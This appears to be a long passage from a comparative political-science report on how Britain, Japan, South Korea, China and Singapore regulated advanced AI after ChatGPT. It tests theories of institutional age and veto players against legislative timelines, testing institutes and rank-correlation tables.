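The European Union and the United States both have many veto players, so comparing them can't show how a government regulates AI when few people can block it. They also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of age. Five other countries allow better comparisons. Britain, Japan and South Korea are all rich democracies, but Britain's last institutional break was centuries ago, Japan's about eighty years ago and South Korea's about forty years ago. In China and Singapore, one party has controlled the legislature for decades. If Olson was right about age, South Korea should be the quickest of the three democracies and Britain the slowest. If veto players matter more, China and Singapore should have acted early, and Britain, where one party usually has a majority, should not be far behind.

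### Britain: a testing institute without a law

Britain was one of the first countries to set up a government team to test advanced AI models. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models. By 2 November, when Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, they had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. They did not need a new law, because a British government can create a unit inside a department with money Parliament has already approved. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute.

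The institute has more technical staff than most regulators can recruit. The minister for AI told Parliament that it has more than 100 specialists (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science and technology department that ran it at the time. AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, according to its website, so Britain seems to have avoided the hiring rules that Pahlka describes in American agencies.

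However, developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that a developer will act if the institute judges a model less safe than the developer does. Narayan's statement describes weeks of talks with developers and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to unreleased models, which suggests that Britain had been in danger of losing that access.

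Before it won the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to make some of these arrangements compulsory. Ministers planned a bill that would have required companies to submit models to the institute for evaluation, but they never introduced it.

| Date | The government's position on a law for the most advanced models |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour's manifesto promises binding regulation of the few companies that develop them |
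| July 2024 | The King's Speech, which lists planned laws, promises only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation |
| March 2025 | The expected date for the bill passes without one |
| May 2026 | The next King's Speech contains no AI bill |
| September 2026 | The AI minister declines to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" |
| December 2026 | The business secretary rejects a legal duty to test models before release |

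Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, traces the wording up to May 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government's legislative programme that month did include a plan for "sandboxes", in which companies may test new products under controlled conditions. This plan would relax rules rather than add them.

Parliament was not an obstacle to the law. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them, and by convention it does not vote down a bill the governing party promised in its manifesto. By Tsebelis's count, Britain had one veto player throughout, the governing party, which had promised the law.

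The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made this a crime in June 2025, and the offence took effect in February 2026. Britain's age and majority party were the same in both cases, so neither age nor veto players can explain why the government kept only one of the two promises. Like the nudifier apps that the EU banned, deepfakes had visible victims and few defenders. Rules for advanced models would have imposed costs on a few large foreign companies whose cooperation ministers wanted.

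The UK's copyright dispute provides some support for Olson. By late 2025 ministers were planning a broader bill that would cover both AI technology and its use of copyrighted work, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025). Publishers, record companies and musicians' organisations, some more than a century old, were already fighting a proposal to let developers train on copyrighted work unless its owners objected, and in spring 2025 the House of Lords had repeatedly amended a different bill on their behalf. Adding safety duties to this dispute probably made the AI bill slower to prepare. But these old organisations wanted stricter rules for developers, and ministers could have put the safety duties in a separate bill.

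Dependence on American developers is a better explanation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, publicly gave a similar reason, worrying that Britain might legislate and then lose "access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

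A foreign developer can put pressure on Parliament over a law by withholding a product, but it is not a veto player, because Parliament does not need its consent. Neither a count of domestic veto players nor a measure of a country's age would capture this pressure.

Ministers have given other reasons. In September 2026 Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. A developer that copies work without a licence risks a civil claim from the owner, but no law forbids training a model. The limits Narayan described would also not stop companies from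 training models abroad and selling them in Britain.

The government moved faster when it could use a bill that was already before Parliament. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help them find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation, which they write under powers from an existing act. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

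If that reading is right, Britain may gain substantial powers over developers without passing an AI act. Such a clause is easier to accept than a fixed duty because ministers need not confront any developer until they use it. But a power that ministers are afraid to use would add little to the institute's voluntary arrangements. Seven weeks after proposing the clause, the government was still refusing to make testing compulsory.

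British governments can reorganise themselves easily, which is also a weakness. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the department that had run the institute. The institute survived and was testing new models in October. But no statute protects it, so a later government could close it as quickly as it was created.

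### Japan: a statute that relies on cooperation

Japan's constitution took effect in 1947, during the American occupation, and nobody has amended it since. By Olson's reasoning, Japan should be less sclerotic than Britain but more so than South Korea. Japan passed an AI statute before South Korea's took effect, but Japan's imposes no penalties.

In February 2024 a project team in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a stricter law that would have let the government designate the developers of the most powerful models, require them to test for dangers and punish those that did not comply. A government panel of experts then recommended relying on existing laws and companies' own efforts wherever possible, and the cabinet followed its advice.

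Japan's government sent the AI Promotion Act to parliament on 28 February 2025. The lower house passed it in April and the upper house on 28 May. Most of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. The act sets up a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, and requires the government to adopt a national plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures. When AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and give the companies involved advice or guidance, but they cannot fine anyone under the act.

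The government had no majority in the lower house at the time, so it needed opposition votes. Nearly every party will accept a law that costs companies almost nothing and promises support for research, which may explain why the bill avoided the delay or defeat we would expect from Tsebelis's theory. The number of veto players may therefore have affected the act's contents more than how quickly it passed. But even a government with a large majority might have chosen the same approach, since the expert panel had recommended it before the bill reached parliament.

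Legal tradition is another explanation. Japanese ministries have long used "administrative guidance", in which officials ask a company to change its behaviour without ordering it to. Companies often comply because they need the ministry's goodwill in other matters, such as licences. A statute without fines may therefore have more influence in Japan than it would in the United States. This approach should work better on Japanese companies, which deal with the ministries constantly, than on a developer in California.

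An early test came in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop Grok users from making sexualised images of real people. X tightened its restrictions that month, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing it, so it is unclear whether Japan's request alone would have been enough.

Japan revises its guidance readily. Two ministries published guidelines for AI businesses in April 2024 and updated them in March 2025. In December 2025 the government adopted its first national AI plan and new guidelines under the act. These revisions took about a year or less, but they did not have to pass a vote or withstand a lawsuit, and they took no money from anyone.

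The Japan AI Safety Institute, the country's testing body, opened in February 2024 and belongs to a government agency for information technology. It began with a few dozen people, far fewer than its British counterpart. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a target of about 200 staff, citing the British institute as the model.

### South Korea: a divided government passes a binding law

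South Korea adopted its present constitution in 1987, after mass protests against military rule. It is the youngest of the three democracies and the only one with a general AI law that carries penalties.

The law took more than four years to pass. Members of the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament, proposed the first bills in 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged several of them into one bill, which would have let companies release AI products first and regulated those products afterwards. Civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

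Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 new bills, some mainly to promote the industry and others mainly to regulate it. A committee combined them in November 2024. The resulting AI Basic Act gave industry support for research and data centres. For those who wanted regulation, it imposed duties for risky uses, though not the outright bans that some campaigners wanted. Ganghof thinks veto player models overlook this sort of bargain across issues.

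South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him eleven days later. His party was in the minority, and the acting president had vetoed six other bills a week before the vote. South Korea therefore had more active veto players than Britain, as well as a constitutional crisis, yet it passed an AI law and Britain did not.

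The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties fall on three groups:

- Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output.
- Companies whose AI has a large effect on people's lives, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, keep human oversight and be able to explain results.
- Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce risks over the model's lifetime. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and officials said at the start that no Korean model reached it.

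Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives officials somebody to contact and, if necessary, to penalise.

The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much every minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, except perhaps in extreme cases. Outside such cases, fines will start in January 2027 at the earliest, about 50 months after the release of ChatGPT. California could fine developers after 37 months, and the EU after 44.

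Sim (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud division has praised this gentle start as a useful example for other countries. The act covers Amazon's services, so the praise could mean that the rules are well designed or that they are undemanding. There will be little evidence either way until the grace period ends.

South Korea's National Assembly has already amended the AI Basic Act. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, six months after the act itself, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), a review of the first half-year by the Korean newspaper Edaily. They direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provide help for people who have difficulty using AI. Companies were still complaining that they could not tell whether their systems counted as "high-impact". The Assembly can evidently revise the act quickly, but these amendments added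 support for industry and users without clarifying which systems the high-impact duties cover.

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the act passed and more than a year after Britain opened one. It placed the institute inside a state electronics research institute and planned for about 30 staff.

### Age gives opposite answers for laws and testing

The three democracies rank differently depending on which part of oversight agility one measures. The table gives months since the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

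| | South Korea | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last institutional break | 1987 | 1945–47 | 17th century |
| Government testing body opens | 24 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| General AI statute takes effect | 37 months | 30 months | None after 48 months |
| General AI statute with penalties takes effect | 37 months | None | None |

Of the three countries, only the youngest has a statute with penalties, which fits Olson's theory, but chance alone would produce that result one time in three. The testing bodies opened in order of age, oldest first, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Chance alone would produce that order one time in six, so it is slightly stronger evidence against Olson than the statutes are for him. Both results are too weak to persuade someone who doesn't already agree with them.

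The histories of the three laws are more useful than the ranking. If old coalitions had blocked a British AI law, we would expect to find professional bodies, unions or established trade associations lobbying against it and ministers giving way. The public record instead shows that ministers were worried about American companies and the American government. In South Korea, disagreement between industry and human rights groups delayed the first bill, and many of those groups were young. Olson's theory could still be right about other kinds of law, but in these countries his mechanism is hard to find even where the result fits his prediction.

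The executive branch created the testing body in Britain, Japan and South Korea without waiting for legislation, which may be why the countries' constitutions had so little effect on the timing. The British government was hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023 and wanted something to announce. Japan and South Korea followed, partly to join the international network of such institutes formed in 2024.

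### China: quick ministries and a pending law

China's last great upheaval was the revolution of 1949. Few outsiders doubt that the Communist Party's top leaders can make or stop any law, so a simple count gives China one veto player. China did issue its first rules for generative AI quickly.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT appeared. It accepted public comments until 10 May. On 13 July it and six other government bodies published the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft was published. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which it had proposed two years earlier.

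China's national legislature played no part in making the Interim Measures. Chinese law lets ministries issue "departmental rules" within their own fields on the basis of existing statutes, and the Measures are based on earlier laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. They require companies that offer generative AI to the public to use lawful training data, protect personal information, label certain output and prevent illegal content, including content that threatens the state. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can demand corrections, suspend a service or impose fines under the earlier laws.

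China's assessment follows a 2024 technical standard that requires companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Companies must show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable, and that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Provincial and national officials check the results before registering a service, and they had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Much of this testing concerns politically sensitive speech, so it provides little evidence about whether China could detect a model that helps users build weapons or evades human control.

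China has relied mostly on voluntary guidance for catastrophic AI risks. A standards committee published a national framework for AI safety in September 2024 and a second version a year later, which gives more attention to loss of control. The framework has no penalties. A fair comparison with California's law on advanced models, which covers catastrophic risks, would therefore count China as having issued guidance, not as the first to regulate. China did impose binding rules on developers early, but these were for control of information, the area its leaders care about most.

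Some Chinese rules also take longer. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2024, and the final version took effect almost a year later, on 1 September 2025. That was nearly three times as long as the Interim Measures took. The labelling rules required platforms and app stores to check for labels, so companies probably needed more time to adapt their systems.

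A general AI law has taken much longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plan in June 2023 and again in 2024, but in its 2025 plan it promised only to advance legislation on AI. In October 2025 the legislature added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports research and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, published that month by the news site ifeng.

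No law had followed by early December, but that means little because a Chinese bill normally gets three readings in the legislature's standing committee. The committee meets about every two months, so a bill would take around four months to pass after its first reading even if nobody objected. The delay since 2023 is harder to explain in a government with one veto player.

Leaders may see little need for the law as long as ministries can act without it. But where no higher law provides a penalty, a ministry can generally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. The government would need a statute or a State Council regulation to threaten large developers with heavier fines for new kinds of misconduct. It has adopted neither, which suggests that leaders have not wanted such fines enough, perhaps because they fear slowing Chinese companies in their competition with American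 ones.

Another possibility is conflict between ministries. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the economic planning agency all have a claim to regulate AI, and a general law would have to settle which of them leads. Political scientists who study China have long argued that ministries of equal rank cannot give one another orders, so a policy that involves several of them is often delayed until they agree or their superiors decide. If so, China has more veto players in practice than on paper, at least on matters that do not have its leaders' full attention.

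The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right. China publishes drafts and final texts but usually not the comments that companies and ministries submit, nor records of the meetings where officials decide. Researchers have to either interview participants, who may exaggerate their influence or avoid mentioning disputes, or compare drafts with final texts. For example, the draft of the Interim Measures required training data to be true and accurate and provided for fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final text called only for effective steps to improve the data, dropped the separate fines and exempted systems that are not open to the public. Somebody plainly argued for industry, but it could have been the companies, the economic planning agency or legal scholars.

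Secrecy affects any ranking of governments by veto players. In Washington, Senator Blackburn's withdrawal from the preemption compromise was front-page news. A similar refusal inside a Chinese ministry would probably leave no public trace, so a researcher would record no obstruction.

### Singapore: free to regulate, mostly choosing not to

Singapore has been independent since 1965, and the People's Action Party has governed it throughout. The party won 87 of the 97 elected seats in May 2025. Parliament has one chamber, and party discipline is strict. If having few veto players were enough to produce binding AI rules, Singapore should have been among the first countries to adopt them.

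Singapore produced some of the first guidance on AI governance. The government published a Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. It added a framework for generative AI in May 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), a law firm publication, lists the agent framework among the early steps on agents. None of these documents carries a penalty. For example, they advise companies to decide who is accountable for an AI system, limit what an agent can do and keep a person responsible for important decisions.

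Singapore's government also gives companies tools for checking their own AI systems. AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines software tests with a questionnaire about how a company manages its AI. Project Moonshot, from 2024, tests large language models with standard sets of questions and simulated attacks. Companies run the tools themselves and decide whether to publish the results. In May 2024 Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Singapore issued a toolkit on managing AI risks for banks, whose regulator already has strong legal powers.

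Singapore can pass a binding rule quickly when its leaders want one. On 9 September 2024 the government introduced a bill to ban realistic AI-generated or manipulated videos, images and recordings of candidates during elections. Parliament passed it five weeks later, on 15 October. A social media company that ignores an order to remove such material risks a fine of up to S$1 million, about $770,000. The ban was in place for the May 2025 election. In November 2025 Parliament created a commission that can order platforms to remove harmful material, including intimate deepfakes.

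Singapore's government faces little obstruction, so it has been able to regulate quickly what people publish with AI, but it has not imposed general duties on the companies that develop it. The government says it wants to learn from its voluntary frameworks before legislating. It also wants technology companies to keep their regional offices in Singapore, and it probably has little influence over models that American and Chinese companies design for the whole world.

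### What few veto players can and cannot explain

Britain, China and Singapore have few formal obstacles to new laws, but their AI rules are very different. Japan and South Korea both passed general AI statutes while their governments lacked a parliamentary majority.

| Country | Who had to agree to a law | General rules for AI developers in December 2026 | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The majority party in the House of Commons | None; testing is voluntary | Amendment to the cyber bill proposed in October 2026 |
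| Singapore | The governing party | Guidance only | Framework for AI agents, January 2026 |
| China | The Communist Party leadership, and perhaps several ministries | Binding rules on public generative AI services; no general law | Separate labelling rules, September 2025 |
| Japan | Both chambers, with opposition votes in the lower house | Statute without fines | Guidelines under the act, December 2025 |
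| South Korea | One chamber, and a president from a different party | Statute with small fines, not yet imposed | Amendment in force July 2026 |

This is consistent with Tsebelis's theory. He does not claim that a government with few veto players will make changes, since it may prefer the status quo. Low obstruction should therefore produce more varied results, not always faster ones, and the three countries do vary. For a forecaster, then, a low count rules out very little. Knowing only that Singapore has one veto player, we could not have said whether it would pass the world's strictest AI law or none.

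The two divided governments passed weak laws. Japan's act has no fines, and South Korea's fines are tiny. If either government had proposed penalties as large as the EU's, its opponents would have had more reason to reject the bill. Veto players may therefore have weakened the statutes, but a researcher who counted only whether a country has an AI statute would conclude that they make no difference.

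### Where the developers are

Most companies that build the most advanced models are American or Chinese, which helps explain which governments are willing to bind them. Suppose an American developer earns $2 a year in profit per resident of a country, and a testing law there would cost it $30 million a year. It would stay in any country with more than 15 million people. Singapore has about 6 million, so the developer would lose money by staying. Before paying for the tests, it would earn about $138 million a year in Britain, about $104 million in South Korea and about $900 million in the EU.

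The figures are invented, but they suggest that a company's threat to leave is credible in Singapore and less so in Britain. This is consistent with the EU's experience, where the main American developers kept selling after their duties took effect in August 2025, although some have released particular products late. Reynolds's warning that a law could deprive Britain of the newest models is therefore more convincing as a prediction of delays than of complete withdrawal.

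His officials' worry about the testing institute is harder to dismiss. A developer earns little or nothing directly by showing an unreleased model to British officials, so it loses little by refusing. A law that made testing compulsory could require access to models on sale in Britain, but it would be difficult to enforce against a company still testing a model in California and undecided about where to sell it. Britain's main strength in AI oversight depends on goodwill that a binding law might damage, so its ministers have a reason to hesitate that ministers in a country without such an institute would not have.

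China's position is almost the opposite. Its regulators have authority over the country's own developers, which must register before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, so the government does not risk losing early access to American models. South Korea is in between. Companies such as Naver and LG build large models at home and lobby in Seoul, but the act also applies to foreign services, and Korean firms would have objected to duties that their American competitors could avoid.

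Security fears have had different effects on these governments. In China they encouraged early binding rules on content. In Britain they contributed to the creation of the testing institute and the inclusion of AI in the cyber bill, but they also made ministers anxious to keep their pre-release access to American models. In late November 2026 Burnham told Parliament that a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department had probably involved AI. Khan (2026) reports in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that he responded with four principles, including human control and independent verification, and proposed a review of the government's cyber defences, but did not commit to a new law. The attack made the danger more visible, but Britain still depended on the companies it would have to regulate.

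## Testing the theory as a forecast across governments

Explaining today why Britain has no AI law is easier than predicting it in 2022 would have been, because a researcher who knows the outcome can choose whichever theory fits. A harder test of Olson's theory is to ask which governments a forecaster using it on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have expected to be first to impose binding rules on developers of such systems.

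### Seven governments ranked by age

Olson's theory suggests that the governments with the most recent institutional breaks will act first. The test ranks governments by years since their last break and compares that ranking with the number of months until each government's first binding national or EU-wide rule on generative or general-purpose models took effect. Only rules still in force in December 2026 count, and laws against a single misuse, such as fake election videos, do not. The United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore have no such rule, so they tie for last. Japan's AI statute does not count because it carries no penalties.

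Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

| Government | Last break | Age rank (1 = youngest) | Months to first rule | Speed rank (1 = fastest) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
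| South Korea | 1987 | 1 | 37 | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 1965 | 2 | none | 5.5 | 12.25 |
| European Union | 1957 | 3 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 1949 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Japan | 1947 | 5 | none | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| United States | 1865 | 6 | none | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Britain | 1689 | 7 | none | 5.5 | 2.25 |

The last column adds up to 29, so the formula gives 1 − 174/336, or 0.48. That formula is exact only when no two cases share a rank, and four of the seven cases tie in one of the rankings. The version corrected for this tie is (51 − Σd²)/50.75, which gives 0.43.

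Older governments tended to be slower, as Olson would expect. The theory correctly placed Britain and the United States at the bottom, but it ranked Singapore second and China only fourth. With seven cases and no ties, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A correlation of 0.43 or more in the direction Olson predicted would occur by chance about one time in six.

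### Seven governments ranked by political constraints

Tsebelis's theory suggests ranking governments instead by how hard it is to change policy. The Inter-American Development Bank's *The Database of Political Institutions 2020 (DPI2020)* (2021) records checks and balances in about 180 countries from 1975 to 2020. Witold Henisz, a professor at the Wharton business school, built a more specialised measure, the Political Constraints Index, which runs from 0 to 1. According to QoG's *Political Constraints Index III*, a country's score rises with the number of branches that can veto a change and falls if one party or coalition controls them all. The score also depends on how many parties divide each chamber. A fragmented chamber makes it harder for a government to change policy if its own side controls the chamber, and easier if its opponents do.

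The Wharton ESG Initiative's *The ESG Initiative presents an update to the POLCON dataset* reports recent average POLCON scores of about 0.75 for OECD countries and 0.4 for the world. A country's score can change even if its constitution does not. The Philippines' score fell by 0.73 points between 2016 and 2021, after voters elected Rodrigo Duterte president, under the constitution in force since 1987.

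Both datasets score countries, so a forecaster has to apply the index's rules to the EU to rank it. Based on institutions in January 2023, China ranks lowest on constraints because nobody outside the party leadership has an effective veto. Singapore is next because one party held nearly every seat in its only chamber. The EU plausibly ranks highest because no party controls its Parliament, Council or Commission. The order of Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States is less clear, but it makes little difference, since the correlation between constraints and slowness lies between −0.08 and 0.22 across all 24 possible orders.

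Knowing how constrained each government was would therefore have barely helped a forecaster. But much of this is due to the EU, which has many veto players and an early law. Among the other six governments, the correlation lies between 0.17 and 0.68.

The index has other weaknesses as a forecasting tool. It describes each country as it stood on 1 January, so its 2023 figure for the United States shows a united government, even though Republicans took over the House of Representatives two days later. QoG's *Political Constraints Index V* describes a version that adds courts and regional governments as veto points. Treating regional governments this way may be right for a national statute, but American states have also passed their own laws when Congress was blocked, as California did with its law on advanced models. NBER's *Political Constraint Dataset (POLCON)* cautions that the scores depend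 on strong assumptions about each actor's veto power.

### How much depends on the coding

Most of the dates in the first table are debatable. The count for the United States could start with its constitution of 1789 instead of the end of the Civil War. The count for the EU could start in 1993, when the Maastricht Treaty created it in its present form, instead of with the founding treaty of 1957. China's could arguably start in 1976, at the end of the Cultural Revolution, which dismantled much of the country's bureaucracy, instead of with the revolution of 1949.

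The outcome is also debatable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound developers of the largest models until his successor revoked it. If the order counts, the United States moves from joint last to second, at 11 months.

| Coding choice | Correlation of slowness with age | Correlation of slowness with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.43 | −0.08 to 0.22 |
| United States from 1789 | 0.43 | no change |
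| EU from 1993 | 0.61 | no change |
| EU from 1993 and China from 1976 | 0.79 | no change |
| First table's dates, with Biden's order as the first American rule | 0.04 | −0.15 to 0.37 |
| First table's dates, with time to first revision as the outcome | 0.67 | −0.47 to 0.06 |

The choice of date for the United States doesn't affect the correlation, because the country is the second-oldest of the seven either way. The other choices change it a great deal. Choosing two defensible dates that favour Olson's theory gives a correlation of 0.79. That looks significant, but because of the ties, chance would produce a correlation that strong, in one direction or the other, nearly 6 per cent of the time, even before allowing for the choice of dates. Counting one revoked order eliminates the correlation.

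The last row shows the time from a rule's entry into force to its first change. South Korea amended its act after about 6 months, the EU after 24, and China added separate labelling rules after just over 24. The three changed their rules in order of age, youngest first, but three cases would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The other four governments had nothing to revise and come last again, so this test largely repeats the first. The changes also differ in kind, since the EU mostly postponed duties while China imposed new ones.

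A much simpler rule, to expect action from governments that had already started, would have done better than either theory. In November 2022 the EU was already negotiating its AI Act, South Korean legislators had been discussing AI bills for two years, and China had just issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for media that AI generates or alters. A forecaster using this rule would have picked the three governments that later bound developers. A random choice of three would do so one time in 35. But the rule benefits from hindsight. Members of the US Congress had also introduced AI bills by then, and a forecaster would have needed a reason to take the Korean bills more seriously.

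### Twenty middle powers

A larger sample would help, but it requires deciding what to rank. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a frontier AI developer. They read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and recorded every provision on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or reporting serious incidents. Only 22 per cent of the 382 provisions were in binding law.

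They identified six kinds of arrangement:

| Arrangement | Clearest examples |
|---|---|
| One general AI statute with detailed rules beneath it | South Korea |
| Binding law inherited from the EU, with guidance added at home | France, Germany |
| Many guidelines and narrower laws, with no general statute | Britain, Australia |
| A national strategy in place and a general law still pending | Kenya, and in part Brazil |
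| Binding rules in a few sectors, with general guidance | Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |
| A bill and nothing in force | Chile, Nigeria |

Schwab and her colleagues do not rank these from weak to strong, because countries have filled different gaps. Peru and Switzerland prohibit certain uses of AI but have no rules on testing or incident reports. Nigeria's bill would require risk assessment and testing but would not prohibit any uses of AI.

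The mapping provides little support for Olson's theory. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions in force. They include Switzerland, as the theory would predict, but also Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, whose constitutions date from 2010, 1999 and 1996. South Korea and Brazil, with constitutions from the late 1980s, do have binding provisions, but so does Britain, which has 12. All of Britain's are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Most of the binding provisions in the sample are from the EU (26) and Brazil (18).

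The twenty countries in these counts are not a random sample, because Schwab and colleagues chose them for variety and partly by which languages the team could read. The counts leave out defence and national security. They also usually include no more than one provision per section of a law, so a long statute scores higher than a short one that demands more.

Companies can also treat guidance as binding when the law does not. Japan has no binding provision in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Ranking Japan last may therefore understate its officials' influence.

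### Rival predictors

Several researchers have used statistics to study what leads governments, mostly American states, to adopt AI policy. None of their studies included the age of institutions or the number of interest groups, so they cannot test Olson's theory directly, but they can show whether other predictors do better.

There is some evidence that party control predicts which states adopt AI laws. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt a law, but this result was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. The governor's party, the average ideology of legislators and whether a neighbouring state had acted made no clear difference.

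Party may matter more now than it once did. At first, votes on AI split along party lines less than other votes did, but by 2022 they split slightly more. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) traces how American AI policymaking lost its early appearance of bipartisanship. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers 385 later bills and reports the most activity in Democratic-leaning states with young populations and in rich states with Democratic governors. A young population doesn't imply young institutions, since New York has an old government and relatively young residents. A forecaster who relied on the early data would have underrated party. The effect may be peculiar to America, but a change of government has also mattered in Chile, where the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported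 the AI bill it inherited.

State capacity seems to help governments introduce legislation more than pass it. Denford and his colleagues distinguish states that lack the money and expertise to act from states that prefer not to. Their follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), found that rich and highly educated states introduce more bills but more of those bills fail, perhaps because ambitious bills attract more opponents. Bills that set up governance structures, which are easier to support than rules that tell a company what to do, did best, with 44 of 114 passing.

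The method behind both studies, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The follow-up used six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways if each is either present or absent. That is more than the number of states, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. Capacity could explain little about the seven governments in the test above, because all seven have capable administrations. Schwab and colleagues scored their twenty jurisdictions on a mixture of economic weight, computing, diplomacy and other strengths. Japan came third and has no binding provision, while Peru came second from last and has a binding criminal law.

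The evidence on perceived threat is thin. *Destined for Balance* (Sun and Chen, 2025) compared eight countries and found that income and research capacity mattered more than ethical risk in explaining whether a country centralised its AI governance. But the study examined the form of governance, not its speed. It also measured risk partly by the incidents each government reported, and what a government reports depends on how hard it looks for incidents.

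Economic anxiety appears to slow AI policy. Parinandi and colleagues found fewer new AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high, and suggest that legislators feared they would seem to neglect jobs. European governments, by contrast, made more economic reforms in recessions. The inflation result is weak because the researchers used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. With so few years of data, the effect of inflation is hard to separate from that of other events. The data also end three months before the release of ChatGPT.

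A government may also regulate early because it sees a threat to itself. *Lawful but Awful* (2025), a worldwide survey of laws against false information online, found that less free and poorer countries tended to adopt such laws first. China's early rules on generative AI, which deal largely with political content, are consistent with that finding. A forecaster who expected only rich countries with strong safety agencies to act early would have missed this pattern.

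Delegated powers look like the most useful of these predictors for speed. China's ministries and President Biden took the two earliest national measures after ChatGPT's release, both using powers delegated under existing laws. The EU and South Korea needed new legislation, and their rules applied roughly two years later. These are only four cases, and the American order did not last. But a forecaster can check in advance whether some office already has the power to bind developers more easily than they can assess the strength of a coalition.

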